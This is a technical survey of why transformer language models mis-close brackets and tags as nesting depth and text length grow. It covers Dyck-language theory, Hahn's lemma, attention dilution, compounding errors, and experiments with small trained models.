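# How language models lose track of open structure at greater depth and length

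## What open structure is and how a model can lose it

Open structure is anything a text has begun but not yet finished, such as an opening bracket without its partner, a markup tag without its end tag, or a list that is meant to have ten items but has only six so far. Large language models write text one token at a time, where a token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. The token that ends an open structure is its *closer*. Much of what these models write goes to other software as data, web pages or code, and one misplaced bracket can make a whole output unreadable to that software. Such mistakes become more common as nesting gets deeper and text gets longer, and several different faults could cause them.

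JSON, a text format for exchanging data, is a convenient example. Its standard is set out in *The JavaScript Object Notation (JSON) Data Interchange Format* (Bray, 2017). Curly brackets enclose an object, a set of named values, and square brackets enclose an array, an ordered list. The fragment `{"a": [1, {"b": 2}]}` is an object that contains an array that contains another object. Here is the fragment from left to right, with each quoted name as a single token.

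| Tokens read | Still open, outermost first | Depth | Closer due |
|---|---|---|---|
| `{` | `{` | 1 | `}` |
| `"a"` `:` | `{` | 1 | `}` |
| `[` | `{` `[` | 2 | `]` |
| `1` `,` | `{` `[` | 2 | `]` |
| `{` | `{` `[` `{` | 3 | `}` |
| `"b"` `:` `2` | `{` `[` `{` | 3 | `}` |
| `}` | `{` `[` | 2 | `]` |
| `]` | `{` | 1 | `}` |
| `}` | nothing | 0 | none |

The last column gives the only closer that could be correct if a closer comes next. A closer isn't always allowed; after a colon, for instance, a value must come first. The second column is a stack. Each opener goes on the end of it, and each closer removes the last entry, which must be of the same type. The size of the stack is the nesting depth, and *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages* (2021) gives an equivalent formula, the number of openers so far minus the number of closers so far. Real tokenizers may merge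 `]}` into one token, in which case the model chooses both closers at once.

Without its names and numbers, the fragment is `{[{}]}`, which formal language theory calls a Dyck word. Dyck-1 is the set of correctly nested strings over one type of bracket. A counter can check these strings by adding one for each opener and subtracting one for each closer. The count must never go below zero and must finish at zero. The string `())(` has two openers and two closers, but it fails at its third character, where the count drops below zero. Dyck-k allows k types of bracket, and counting is not enough when k is greater than one. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) gives the standard pair of examples, `[()]`, which is valid, and `([)]`, which is not, although each bracket appears equally often in both. With more than one type, a checker must track the sequence of openers, as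 Dietz and Klakow (2021) point out in *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning with discrete interfaces to learn the Dyck Language*.

Remembering the type of each open bracket takes more memory than counting them. With k types of bracket and D brackets open, the stack can hold k^D different sequences. Hewitt, Hahn and colleagues (2020) prove in *RNNs can generate bounded hierarchical languages with optimal memory* that any program that reads from left to right with a fixed memory must distinguish all of these sequences, which takes D log₂ k bits. JSON has two types of bracket, so at depth 10 there are 1,024 possible stacks and the program needs 10 bits. A bare counter at the same depth distinguishes 11 values and needs fewer than 4 bits. Markup with 100 different tag names needs about 66. These amounts are small compared with the thousands of numbers in a current model's internal vectors, so at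 ordinary depths storing the stack is probably less difficult than working out what belongs on it and finding it again. Theorists often cap the depth and study Dyck-(k,D), the Dyck-k strings whose depth never exceeds D. One reason for the cap is that clauses embedded inside clauses rarely go deeper than three in human language, according to corpus work cited by Hewitt and colleagues.

### Depth, length and distance

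Nesting depth is the number of structures open at once. Total length is the number of tokens in the text. Distance is the number of tokens between an opener and its closer. In the JSON fragment above, the depth reaches 3, the total length is 13, and the distances are 3 for the inner object, 7 for the array, and 11 for the outer object.

Depth, length and the distance between matching brackets can vary separately. An array of 500 numbers has depth 1, and 999 tokens separate its brackets. Five hundred empty pairs in a row (`[][][]...`) also have depth 1 and about the same length, but no tokens separate matching brackets. If a model handles the pairs but fails on the array, neither depth nor length alone explains the failure.

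Tests that use only brackets tend to mix depth with distance and length. *Separations in the Representational Capabilities of Transformers and Recurrent Architectures* (2024) gives `([])[]` as a string of depth 2 and `([[]])` as one of depth 3. Both have six tokens, but the longest distance, counted as the tokens between an opener and its closer, rises from two to four. In a string nested D levels deep, the outermost pair around the deepest level encloses at least 2(D − 1) tokens, so a bracket-only test cannot raise the depth without also changing the distances. Hewitt and colleagues partly addressed this by averaging, for each distance, the probability that a trained recurrent network gave to the correct closer. Their training strings ran to 84 tokens for a depth limit of 3 and to 180 for a limit of 5, so comparing the two limits still mixes depth with length.

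### How a transformer writes the next closer

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer takes the text so far and assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A separate procedure, the decoder, picks a token and appends it to the text, and the cycle repeats. Greedy decoding picks the most probable token, while sampling draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities.

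Each token position has a running vector called the residual stream, and every layer adds its output to that vector. Information moves between positions only through attention. For each position, an attention head (one of several attention units in a layer) computes weights over that position and the earlier ones. The weights sum to one, and the head returns the weighted average of what those positions supply. The final vector at the last position determines the probabilities for the next token. Unlike the left-to-right program in the memory calculation, a transformer can look back at the openers each time it predicts a token, so it doesn't need to carry the whole stack forward in one vector.

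*Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) describes the simplest case of averaging, in which a head weights all positions equally and so returns the fraction of them that have some property. If openers contribute +1, closers −1 and all other tokens 0, this head returns the depth divided by the number of tokens. A depth of 4 gives 0.04 after 100 tokens but 0.0004 after 10,000, which is only 0.0001 more than a depth of 3 would give. A head can instead concentrate its weight on the one opener that matters, unless the other tokens take too much of that weight, which is the concern behind attention dilution.

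Softmax, the function that produces a model's token probabilities, never outputs exactly zero, so plain sampling can in principle pick an illegal token at any step. Hewitt and colleagues allow for this in their definition of generating a language. Under their definition, a network generates a language if there is some probability threshold for which the valid strings are exactly those whose tokens all exceed it. A network can meet this definition and still occasionally write an invalid string under plain sampling.

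### The errors on the page

Suppose the correct output is again `{"a": [1, {"b": 2}]}`.

| Error | Example |
|---|---|
| Missing closer | `{"a": [1, {"b": 2]}` |
| Surplus closer | `{"a": [1, {"b": 2}]}}` |
| Wrong type of closer | `{"a": [1, {"b": 2]]}` |
| Early stop | `{"a": [1, {"b": 2}`, and the model then produces its end-of-text token |
| Cut off by a token limit | `{"a": [1, {"b": 2}`, and the software running the model then halts it |
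| Wrong item count | `{"a": [1]}`, where the prompt asked for two items |

A missing closer and a closer of the wrong type can look identical at the point of failure. In both examples, a parser (the program that reads the JSON) reaches `]` where `}` should be, and only counting the brackets shows that one text is a bracket short. An early stop and a cut-off output are also identical as text, so telling them apart requires a record of why generation ended. The distinction is important because a cutoff caused by a token limit is not evidence of how well the model tracks brackets.

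A model that stops early may still have kept track of open structure, because it ends its output by predicting a special token, and that prediction can go wrong on its own. *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation* (2020) compared recurrent networks trained with and without such a token on Dyck-(2,m) strings, where m is the depth limit. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was very similar on familiar and unfamiliar strings for the networks without the token but differed substantially for those with it. The networks without the token still fell short of perfect closing on longer sequences. The paper suggests this may be because the training strings held other clues to their length.

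JSON with the wrong number of items still parses, but it isn't what the prompt asked for. This is a schema violation (right syntax, but wrong fields, types or sizes). The other examples in the table are parse failures. A parser can also miss a closing bracket that comes too late. If the inner object should have ended after `2` but the model writes `{"a": [1, {"b": 2, "c": 3}]}`, every bracket matches, but `"c"` is in the wrong object.

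### What each cause would look like

Researchers can seldom identify the cause of an error from the output alone, so they also look at how errors vary with depth and length, at the probabilities before decoding, and at the model's internal vectors. They usually study the vectors by fitting a simple linear model, called a linear probe, to the residual stream and testing whether it can predict a quantity such as the current depth.

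| Candidate cause | Pattern of errors | What a probe finds | Probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representational limit | Failure past some depth, whatever the training | No recoverable state | No better than for wrong tokens |
| Attention dilution | Steady decline as competing tokens increase, at fixed depth | A state that gets harder to recover as the text grows | Falls gradually |
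| Decoding | Errors come and go with the sampling settings | The correct state | High, but the decoder picked another token |
| Read-out failure | Errors persist under greedy decoding | The answer that the model missed | Lower than for the wrong token |

A representational limit is a bound on what a model of fixed size can compute or store. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, which is one reason to suspect a bound tied to nesting depth. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) describes a hand-built transformer for one bracket type and depth 2. It marks adjacent matching pairs, skips over them, and then marks the pairs that are now adjacent. Extending this method would add a round for each further level, but it would take a formal proof to show whether every construction needs those extra rounds.

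Hewitt and colleagues ran into read-out failure while designing a network by hand. A toy case has four bracket types numbered in binary from 00 to 11, and each closer's score is the number of ones its code shares with the code in memory. When the memory holds 01, closers 01 and 11 both score 1, so the output is a tie even though the memory is correct and unambiguous. They fixed this by storing every code together with its negation, so 01 becomes 0110 and 11 becomes 1100. The right closer then scores 2 and the wrong one scores 1.

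The causes in the table are harder to separate than they appear. A model may fail past a certain depth because it cannot represent the structure, or because it could have but never learned to. Altabaa and colleagues found small transformers that could not fit even their training data on parity, the task of telling whether a string of bits has an odd number of ones. They attributed this to an obstacle in training rather than to limits on what the architecture can express. A linear probe can miss a quantity that the model stores nonlinearly, and it can find one that the model never uses. Causes can also combine. If dilution lowers the probability of the right closer from 0.99 to 0.8, greedy decoding still picks it, but sampling now fails one time in five.

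### How small errors compound

A longer output is more likely to contain an error even if none of these causes gets worse. If a model writes each closer correctly 99.9% of the time, and errors are independent, the chance that 1,000 closers are all correct is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. At 99.99% per closer it is about 90%, and at 99% about 1 in 23,000. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) rearrange this formula to show that the chance of success falls to s after ln(s)/ln(p) steps, where p is the accuracy per step. The chance of a flawless output therefore falls to 50% after about 69 closers at 99% accuracy and about 693 at 99.9%.

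The share of valid outputs can thus fall steeply with length even if the model produces the last closer as reliably as the first, so such a fall is not evidence of dilution. This matters for tasks scored by exact match, such as the Dyck task in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a broad benchmark, where an answer with one wrong closer gets the same score as an answer with none right.

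The formula assumes constant accuracy, independent errors and no recovery. In *Beyond Exponential Decay*, Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) dispute the first assumption. They argue that a few key tokens carry most of the risk, and they multiply one term for those tokens by another for the remaining, easy ones. Uneven difficulty alone changes little. If all the risk falls on 50 hard closers out of 1,000, each with a 2% error rate, the average accuracy is still 99.9% and the chance of a flawless output is still 36%. Long outputs do better in their model because they also hypothesize that the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the text. If a text twice as long still has only 50 hard closers, the chance stays at 36%, whereas the simple formula gives 14%. Arbuzov and colleagues present their model as a synthesis of other people's findings and have not fitted it to data. The hypothesis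 is doubtful for brackets wherever longer text is also more deeply nested.

They also argue that errors cluster, and brackets are a good example. Once a model omits a closer, the stack has one more entry than the intended structure, so later closers that fit that structure no longer match the text. For a given number of errors, clustering raises the share of valid outputs. A thousand errors scattered at random over a thousand outputs make about 632 of them invalid, while the same errors grouped ten to an output make only 100 invalid.

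An error can also make later errors more likely, because the model conditions on its own faulty text. This effect is known as exposure bias (*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, 2026). Sinha and colleagues measured such an effect in a task without brackets. They gave models a dictionary that paired words with numbers, asked for a running total over many turns, and altered the history so that a chosen share of the earlier totals was wrong. Accuracy at turn 100 fell as that share rose. Even models with more than 200 billion parameters, which were nearly perfect after a clean history, got worse after a faulty one, but Qwen3 models that reason before they answer did not. *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* (2024) reports a related effect within a single number, where models predict the last digit more accurately when the earlier digits are correct.

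Even a weak effect of this sort compounds over many steps. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) sketches this with a failure rate of q(1 + c)^(t−1) at step t, where q is the rate after a clean history and c is the influence of earlier errors. If q is 0.1% and c is 0.5%, the 500th step fails 1.2% of the time, twelve times as often as the first. These values were chosen here only for illustration, and the paper does not fit either one to data. Older evidence from GPT-2 is compatible with such growth. *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling* (2022) found that the error in the model's probabilities for whole sentences rose faster with sentence length than the average error per token would explain.

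## Proofs about nesting depth and the small transformers that test them

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, but text can nest to any depth, so theorists have asked whether a transformer of fixed size must fail on some bracket strings, however long it trains. They study two tasks. In recognition, the model decides whether a whole string is correctly nested. In generation, it predicts after each token what can come next, as a language model does when it writes JSON.

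### Hahn's proof

Hahn (2019) proved the first limits of this kind in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*. The difficulty is that the correct closing bracket can depend on a single token, however many `[]` pairs follow it. For example, the string `([][][][]` needs a `)` to close it, but if only the first bracket were changed to `[`, it would need a `]`.

Hahn showed in a four-step proof that a single token's influence on the output shrinks as the text grows. Later papers call this result Hahn's lemma. It applies to soft attention, the ordinary kind in which every token receives some weight.

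1. The trained weights do not change, so the scores that a head gives to tokens before the softmax stay between −A and A, for some number A.
2. Among n tokens, no single token can then receive more than 1/(1 + (n − 1)e^(−2A)) of the head's weight. For large n this falls in proportion to 1/n.
3. Replacing one token therefore changes what the head returns at any other position by at most a constant divided by n.
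4. The rest of each layer can magnify this change only by a fixed factor, and the number of layers does not grow, so the final vector also changes by at most a constant divided by n.

If A is 5, for example, a head can give one token up to 96% of its weight among 1,000 tokens, but only about 2% among a million. In very long strings, the two versions produce almost the same final vector, so the model cannot confidently predict `)` after one and `]` after the other. Hahn measured this error as cross-entropy, the average penalty for giving a low probability to the token that comes next. On long random Dyck-2 strings, the cross-entropy stays at least a fixed amount above the best achievable value.

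The proof assumes that the layers, heads and weights stay the same as the text grows. It also assumes Lipschitz continuity, which means that a small change in the input to any part of the network changes its output at most proportionally. The proof limits only the model's confidence. A model that assigns 50.01% probability to the right closer and 49.99% to the wrong one is consistent with the lemma and makes no errors under greedy decoding, but sampling would pick the wrong closer about half the time. Hahn did not prove a limit on accuracy for soft attention. Such a proof for a related task, evaluating Boolean formulas, would settle a long-open problem in complexity theory.

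Hahn proved a limit on accuracy for hard attention, in which a head reads only the token with the highest score. The proof fixes a small share of the tokens so that they attract every head, which leaves the output dependent on a limited number of tokens. For Dyck-1, which has a single bracket type, Hahn makes the first fifth of the string all openers and the last fifth all closers. Whether the string is valid still depends on the middle, but the network's output does not depend on most of it. Therefore, no hard-attention transformer can recognize even Dyck-1 at every length.

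### Right answers with little confidence

Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, showed that a transformer can be right even when its confidence is low. They studied parity rather than brackets, because changing any bit changes the answer. They built by hand a two-layer transformer that decides parity correctly at every length. When the number of tokens n is even, its final score is ±2 tanh(c)/n², where c is any positive constant and the sign is positive for an odd number of ones and negative for an even number. With c = 1 and n = 100, the right answer gets a probability of 50.004%. The model made no errors in tests on strings of up to 1,000 bits, although its cross-entropy approached that of a coin toss, as Hahn's lemma predicts.

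Layer normalization, which rescales each vector to a standard size, can restore the model's confidence. Chiang and Cholak made the last vector hold only the score and its negative, so that rescaling turns even a tiny score into a large one. This violates the lemma's assumption of Lipschitz continuity, but only if the formula omits a small constant that practical implementations add for numerical stability. With the constant, the lemma applies again, and cross-entropy rose with length in their tests.

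Their other task was to say whether a string begins with a 1. It resembles closing the outermost bracket of a long JSON text, because the answer depends on a token at the start. Transformers could learn this task but often failed on strings longer than those in training. When the training strings had 10 symbols, accuracy on strings of 1,000 was barely better than chance.

Chiang and Cholak explain the failure with a one-layer example. In a string of n tokens, the first symbol needs an attention score above ln(n − 1) to guarantee that it outweighs all the others combined. That threshold is 2.2 for 10 tokens and 6.9 for 1,000, and training on short strings does little to push the score past 2.2. When Chiang and Cholak multiplied all attention scores by log n, models trained at every length they tried reached perfect accuracy on the long strings. The same change improved English-to-Vietnamese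 translation by one point on the BLEU quality scale for models trained on sentences of up to 20 tokens and tested on longer ones.

Chiang and Cholak could not get a network to learn parity with any training setup they tried. They built a solution by hand, but its loss oscillated so rapidly as they varied one weight that ordinary training would be unlikely to find the right value. They conclude that three questions are separate: whether a network can recognize a language, whether it can do so with confidence, and whether it can learn to.

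### Why a depth limit changes the answer

Hahn's hard-attention proof works only if depth can grow with length. It sets the first fifth of the string to openers, which means 200 in a row in a string of 1,000 brackets. If the depth limit is D, then D + 1 openers in a row make a string invalid, whatever follows. Hahn notes that the method does not work on languages where a few fixed symbols can settle the answer in this way, so the proof does not apply to Dyck-(k,D).

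*Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages* gives two constructions for Dyck-(k,D). A hard-attention network with D + 1 layers recognizes the language, and a soft-attention network with only two layers generates it. In both, the memory per token in each layer grows only with log k. Attention can look back at the openers, so each token needs only enough memory to name one tag. With 100 tag names, that is about 7 bits, while a left-to-right program needs about 66 bits to keep track of ten open tags.

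For predicting the next token, the two-layer construction also avoids the extra round per level that matching brackets from the inside out requires.

However, a depth limit doesn't remove the problem of confidence. The string `([][][][]` never goes past depth 2, and Hahn's lemma applies to it at any length. A soft-attention network that handles Dyck-(k,D) at every length must either work with small score differences or break one of the lemma's assumptions.

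### Counting brackets by averaging

*Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2024) describes how the two-layer design works. In the first layer, a head averages over all tokens so far, which gives the depth divided by the number of tokens. The layer's feedforward part, which works on each position separately, turns this ratio into a distinct code for each depth. In the second layer, a head attends to the opener to close next, which is the most recent one with the same depth code as the current position.

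The prefix `{[{}` is an example.

| Position | Token | Depth | Output of the averaging head |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `{` | 1 | 1/1 = 1 |
| 2 | `[` | 2 | 2/2 = 1 |
| 3 | `{` | 3 | 3/3 = 1 |
| 4 | `}` | 2 | 2/4 = 0.5 |

The depth at position 4 is 2, and the most recent opener at depth 2 is the `[` at position 2, so the next closer must be `]`. The first three outputs are all 1 although the depths differ, so to recover the depth, the network also needs the number of tokens it has averaged over.

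The signal weakens as the text grows, and by token 1,000 the outputs for depths 3 and 4 differ by only 0.001. The feedforward part has to turn this gap into two clearly different codes. If it gets the depth wrong, the second head looks up an opener at the wrong level, and the model may write the wrong type of closer.

The count itself is not lost, since the signal for depth 4 is always four thirds of the signal for depth 3. In their parity network, Chiang and Cholak recover an exact count from such an average. One head averages the ones, which gives k/n for k ones, and also averages a special token that occurs only once, which gives 1/n. The 1/n serves as a unit of measurement. To test whether k equals some number i, the network computes

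max(0, k − i − 1) − 2 max(0, k − i) + max(0, k − i + 1),

which is 1 when k = i and 0 for every other whole number. All the quantities in the network are divided by n, so the answer is 1/n instead of 1. It is exact, but later layers still have to work with a very small number.

A depth limit helps here too, because a vector of fixed size can hold only so many codes before they become hard to tell apart. The feedforward part needs only 11 codes for a limit of 10, counting depth zero, but without a limit it needs more and more as depth grows.

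Trained models develop something similar. In *How Can Self-Attention Networks Recognize Dyck-n Languages?* (2020), the models learned to attend to the correct earlier bracket. With a start symbol, which let them represent an empty stack, they outperformed LSTMs, a common type of recurrent network, except on longer Dyck-2 strings. Friedman and colleagues found the same two steps in their models, with some differences. The first head attended broadly but gave extra weight to the start token, and it also collected information about positions and bracket types, which the design does not require.

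### Seven theories of what transformers can do

In October 2026, Altabaa and colleagues compared seven theories with the behavior of trained models on tasks including Dyck-1 and Dyck-2. Each theory replaces the transformer with a simpler object and rates a task as easy if that object can do it at every size.

| Theory | What stands in for the transformer | Dyck-1 and Dyck-2 with a depth limit | Dyck-1 without a limit | Dyck-2 without a limit |
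|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star-free | Heads that each read a single earlier token | Easy | Hard | Hard |
| AC⁰ | A fixed number of layers of AND, OR and NOT gates | Easy | Hard | Hard |
| TC⁰ | The same, plus gates that compare a sum with a threshold | Easy | Easy | Easy |
| C-RASP | Programs that count earlier tokens | Easy | Easy | Hard |
| MPC | Many computers that exchange messages for a fixed number of rounds | Easy | Easy | Easy |
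| BAPO | A narrow channel from earlier text to later text | Easy | Hard | Hard |
| Sensitivity | A measure of how often changing one bit changes the answer | No prediction | No prediction | No prediction |

The meaning of a rating depends on the theory. For C-RASP, "easy" means that a program exists and can be compiled into a real transformer. For TC⁰, it means only that the theory does not rule the task out, because TC⁰ circuits can do some things that transformers cannot. Altabaa and colleagues proved the two "hard" ratings within BAPO, but BAPO has no proven relation to transformers, so those ratings may not hold for real ones.

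All six theories that make a prediction agree about strings with a depth limit but disagree about strings without one, mainly because they treat counting differently. Attention heads that read only one token each cannot average over the whole text. C-RASP can count but cannot look up a particular earlier token, so it can handle one bracket type but not two.

### Training small models from scratch

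Altabaa and colleagues then trained small transformers on these tasks. After each bracket, the model had to give the set of tokens that could legally come next. A string counted as correct only if every set was right. The researchers considered a size solved if at least one of five runs, with any of five amounts of training data, got 90% of new strings right.

When the test strings were as long as the training strings, a four-layer model solved Dyck-1 and Dyck-2 at every size from 8 to 256 bracket pairs if nesting depth was limited to 4. Without a depth limit, it solved them only up to 64 pairs. Length alone cannot explain the difference, because the strings with a limit were just as long but much shallower. In random strings with no limit, the maximum depth averages about 13 levels at 64 pairs and about 27 at 256.

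Longer strings are scored more strictly, but that accounts for only a small part of the failure. A string of 64 pairs requires 129 predictions and one of 128 pairs requires 257. If the accuracy per prediction stayed the same and errors were independent, a model that scored 90% at 64 pairs would score 81% at 128. On Dyck-1 the failing models scored only 20% to 33% at 128 pairs and above. A model could score about 25% by treating some bracket as open until the end of every string. The failing models could probably no longer detect when the count returned to zero.

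A second experiment tested length generalization by training models on strings of 8 to 32 pairs and testing them on strings of up to 256. Altabaa and colleagues tried 27 configurations, combining three model sizes with nine ways of encoding position, and ran each with five random seeds. On Dyck-1 without a depth limit, one configuration, with a start token and no position encoding, reached 256 pairs on one of its five seeds. No configuration reached 256 pairs on strings with a depth limit, even though these had been easier when training and test lengths matched.

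The two tasks may differ in how precisely the model has to count. Without a depth limit, a model of Dyck-1 only has to distinguish zero from a positive count. With a limit of 4, it must also detect when the depth is exactly 4, since another opener would then be illegal. This would be harder for an averaging head on longer strings, because the signals for depths 3 and 4 get closer together. Altabaa and colleagues did not test this explanation.

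Their result also contrasts with *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages*, which reports near-perfect accuracy on longer strings with a depth limit. Some of the difference may come from the rule that a whole string counts as wrong if one set is wrong.

### Failures of learning and limits of expressivity

Altabaa and colleagues distinguish what a transformer can express, meaning what some setting of its weights can solve, from what training can find. For example, a simple C-RASP program uses counting to solve Dyck-1 without a depth limit, and the program compiles into a transformer that works at every length. Since a transformer can solve the task, the failures beyond 64 pairs more likely come from training.

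A theory can also make the right prediction for the wrong reason. Star-free, AC⁰ and BAPO correctly predicted all four outcomes when training and test lengths matched: success on both languages with a depth limit and failure on both without one. But they classify Dyck-1 without a limit as hard because their simplified transformers cannot keep an unbounded running count, and the known program shows that real transformers can. The failure on Dyck-2 without a limit is harder to interpret. C-RASP classifies it as hard, but the models failed on it at the same length as on Dyck-1, so both failures may have the same cause.

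Altabaa and colleagues found clearer evidence of a training problem in a task without brackets, where a model had to determine whether a given link appeared in a list of links. Small models failed when the training data labeled only the final answer, but succeeded when the question came first and the data also labeled each link as a match or not. The final answer was the same in both versions, so the failure in the first is weak evidence about what the architecture can express.

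Better data, denser labels or another position encoding might fix a failure of learning, but overcoming a limit of expressivity requires a different architecture or intermediate steps. Pretrained language models behaved differently from these small transformers on many of the same tasks, so the results do not transfer directly to them.

### Depths that training did not include

In the length-generalization test without a depth limit, the longer strings were also deeper, so the effect of new depths can't be separated from that of length. Friedman and colleagues had tested unseen depths more directly in 2024, using very small models with two layers, one attention head per layer and 32-dimensional vectors. The training set held 200,000 strings with 20 bracket types and at most 10 levels of nesting. The researchers measured how often the closing bracket with the highest probability was the right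 one, counting only closing brackets at least 10 positions after their opening brackets.

Accuracy was perfect on familiar bracket patterns and nearly perfect on new patterns of familiar depth. It fell to about 75% on deeper strings that could nest up to 20 levels. Random guessing among 20 bracket types would give 5%, so the models had carried over part of what they learned. They still succeeded in many cases at depths 11 and 12.

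Two findings suggest why accuracy fell. First, the internal codes for the new depths were less clearly separated than those for familiar ones, which makes levels easier to confuse. Second, when Friedman and colleagues made the second-layer head put all its weight on the highest-scoring token, accuracy on the deep strings rose slightly. In some cases, then, the head had ranked the right opener first but given too much weight to other tokens, which is evidence of attention dilution at greater depth. The gain was small, so dilution explains only part of the fall.

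When the models chose the wrong opener at familiar depths, it was often two levels too high or too low. Matching brackets in a pure bracket string always have an even number of tokens between them, and the models had learned to tell odd depths from even ones. JSON lacks this cue because names, numbers and commas also appear between the brackets.

The same paper also tests models on computer code, a more realistic setting. Four-layer models learned to predict the next character in about 200,000 Java functions nested at most three levels deep. Friedman and colleagues then gave them deeper functions, mainly to test whether simplified versions of the models still made the same predictions as the originals. Over all characters, the simplified versions matched the originals about as well on deeper functions as on familiar ones, but for closing brackets alone they matched less well on the deeper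 functions. These comparisons do not measure how often the models closed a bracket wrongly. Friedman and colleagues suggest that bracket types in human-written code often correlate with other features of the context, so a model can predict a closing bracket without relying entirely on a count.

### What the proofs imply for JSON of depth 6

None of these proofs rules out correct JSON at depth 6. With two bracket types and at most six levels, there are 127 possible stacks, including the empty one. Bracket strings with such a depth limit are easy according to every theory in the table that makes a prediction. The hard-attention construction would need seven layers to recognize them, and the soft-attention construction needs two to generate them. Hahn also points out that for any maximum length, someone could build a transformer that makes no mistakes up to that length.

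Hahn's lemma does apply at depth 6 as the text gets longer, but the constants in its proof are too large to establish when the loss of confidence becomes noticeable. For a network with one layer and one head, with A = 5 as before and two tokens whose input vectors differ by one unit, the bound on the change in the final vector is at least 1.9 billion divided by n. The bound therefore allows the final vector to change by more than the input did until the text has about two billion tokens. A token's actual influence may fall much sooner, but only experiments can show that.

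JSON also differs from the strings in the proofs. In `([][][][]`, only the first token shows which closer is due. In a JSON object, every value has a name and a colon before it, so each new entry shows that the enclosing structure is an object and not an array. This should make closers of the wrong type less common than in Dyck-2. It helps less with the number of closers due at the end of a text, although indentation, if present, shows the depth on every line. Quoted strings make JSON harder. In `{"a": "["}`, the square bracket is part of a string and opens nothing, whereas every bracket counts in a Dyck string.

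The constructions show that suitable weights exist, but not that a particular language model has them. If a current model fails on short JSON of depth 6, the proofs give no reason to blame a limit of the transformer architecture. Gaps in the model's training, diluted attention and how the decoder chooses tokens are more plausible causes.

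## Attention dilution in theory and in experiments

An attention head's weights sum to one, so the weight on the one relevant token depends on how many other tokens there are and how far its score exceeds theirs.

### The bound

Suppose the scores in a head differ by at most g. To get a token's weight, the head raises e to the power of the token's score and divides by the sum of the same quantity over all n tokens. The best case for one token is a score exactly g above each of the other n − 1. Only differences between scores matter, so the others can count as 0 and the favored token as g. It then adds e^g to the sum and each of the others adds 1, so its weight is at most

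e^g / (e^g + n − 1).

This is the second step of Hahn's proof with g in place of 2A. Setting the weight to a fixed value w and solving for g gives the gap that a head needs at each length:

g = ln(n − 1) + ln(w / (1 − w)).

| Tokens | Highest possible weight if g = 10 | Gap needed for a weight of 0.5 | Gap needed for a weight of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.96 | 6.9 | 9.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.69 | 9.2 | 11.4 |
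| 100,000 | 0.18 | 11.5 | 13.7 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.02 | 13.8 | 16.0 |

The gap needed to hold a fixed weight grows only with the logarithm of n, by 2.3 for each tenfold increase in length.

Real heads do worse than the bound because some competitors score close to the right token, and a hundred of these can take more weight from it than thousands of low-scoring tokens. If the right opener competes with 9,900 tokens that score 10 points lower, it gets 69% of the weight. If 100 other openers score only 3 points lower, its weight falls to 16%.

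### The dispersion theorem

A model could avoid dilution if the gaps between its attention scores kept growing with the length of the text. In *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2025) prove that these gaps are bounded in an ordinary transformer, so for any positive weight ε, there is a length beyond which no token in any head receives more than ε.

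The theorem has four conditions. The input vectors come from a finite set, such as a fixed vocabulary. The feedforward layers are continuous functions. Each head applies softmax to the whole text. Finally, the temperature inside the head, a number that divides the scores before the softmax, is above zero. (This is separate from the temperature used in sampling.)

The proof shows that attention scores stay within the same limits at every length, so a bound like the one above applies. The input vectors form a finite set, which is closed and bounded, and a continuous layer maps any closed, bounded set to another. Attention returns weighted averages, which stay within the convex hull of the vectors being averaged. The theorem does not cover heads that read only a fixed window of recent tokens or heads that give exactly zero weight to some tokens.

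The theorem does not specify the length at which the loss begins. Veličković and colleagues measured the spread of scores in every head of two of Google's Gemma models, using a code file of about 4,000 tokens. In the 2-billion-parameter model, the spread ranged from 2.28 to 14.78 and averaged 5.69. At the average spread, the bound limits any one token to at most 7% of a head's weight in a text of that length. At the largest spread, the limit is 99.8%, and it is still 72% among a million tokens. Some heads may therefore be able to pick out one token in very long texts, but a large spread does not prove that they do.

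The same researchers trained a small model with one attention head to find the item with the highest priority in a set and report which of ten classes it belonged to. The sets used in training had at most 16 items. Accuracy was 98.6% at 16 items, 89.7% at 128, 53.8% at 1,024 and 12.4% at 16,384. Lowering the head's temperature when its attention was too spread out, without retraining, raised accuracy at 1,024 items only to 57.7%.

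Setting the temperature to zero would remove dilution, but the head would then attend only to the highest-scoring item, which in large sets is often the wrong one. *Attention at Absolute Zero* (2026) separates these two failures. In a task on tables of cards, a fixed temperature chosen for 8 cards failed at 48 cards and above, while a temperature that fell as the logarithm of the number of competing pairs rose worked at every size up to 364. Selecting the wrong item results from small errors in the scores, which no temperature can correct.

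### When dilution leaves the output intact

An attention head can still pass on a token's information when that token has a low attention weight. Before averaging, the head multiplies each token's vector by a learned matrix. If that matrix maps all irrelevant tokens to zero, a relevant token with 2% of the weight still determines the direction of the result, which is one-fiftieth as long as it would be at full weight. Layer normalization can restore the length unless the rest of the vector outweighs the signal.

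Liu, Ash and colleagues (2023), in *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling*, make this argument for a task that requires remembering one bit. A flip-flop string consists of instructions to write, ignore or read, each followed by a bit, and a read must return the last bit written. In `w 0 i 1 i 0 r`, the next symbol must be 0. The ignored bits can be projected out in this way, but earlier writes cannot, because they carry the same kind of information as the last write. Dilution is therefore harmless for strings of any length if the number of writes stays bounded.

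Their experiments are an early example of how hard it is to attribute errors to dilution. They trained transformers on strings of 512 symbols in which 80% of the instructions were "ignore", then tested them on strings of the same length in which "ignore" made up either 98% of the instructions (sparse) or 10% (dense). The expected number of writes is about 26 in a training string, three or four in a sparse test string, and about 115 in a dense one. A six-layer baseline transformer with 19 million parameters made occasional errors on both kinds of test string. A one-layer LSTM made none in any of 100 runs.

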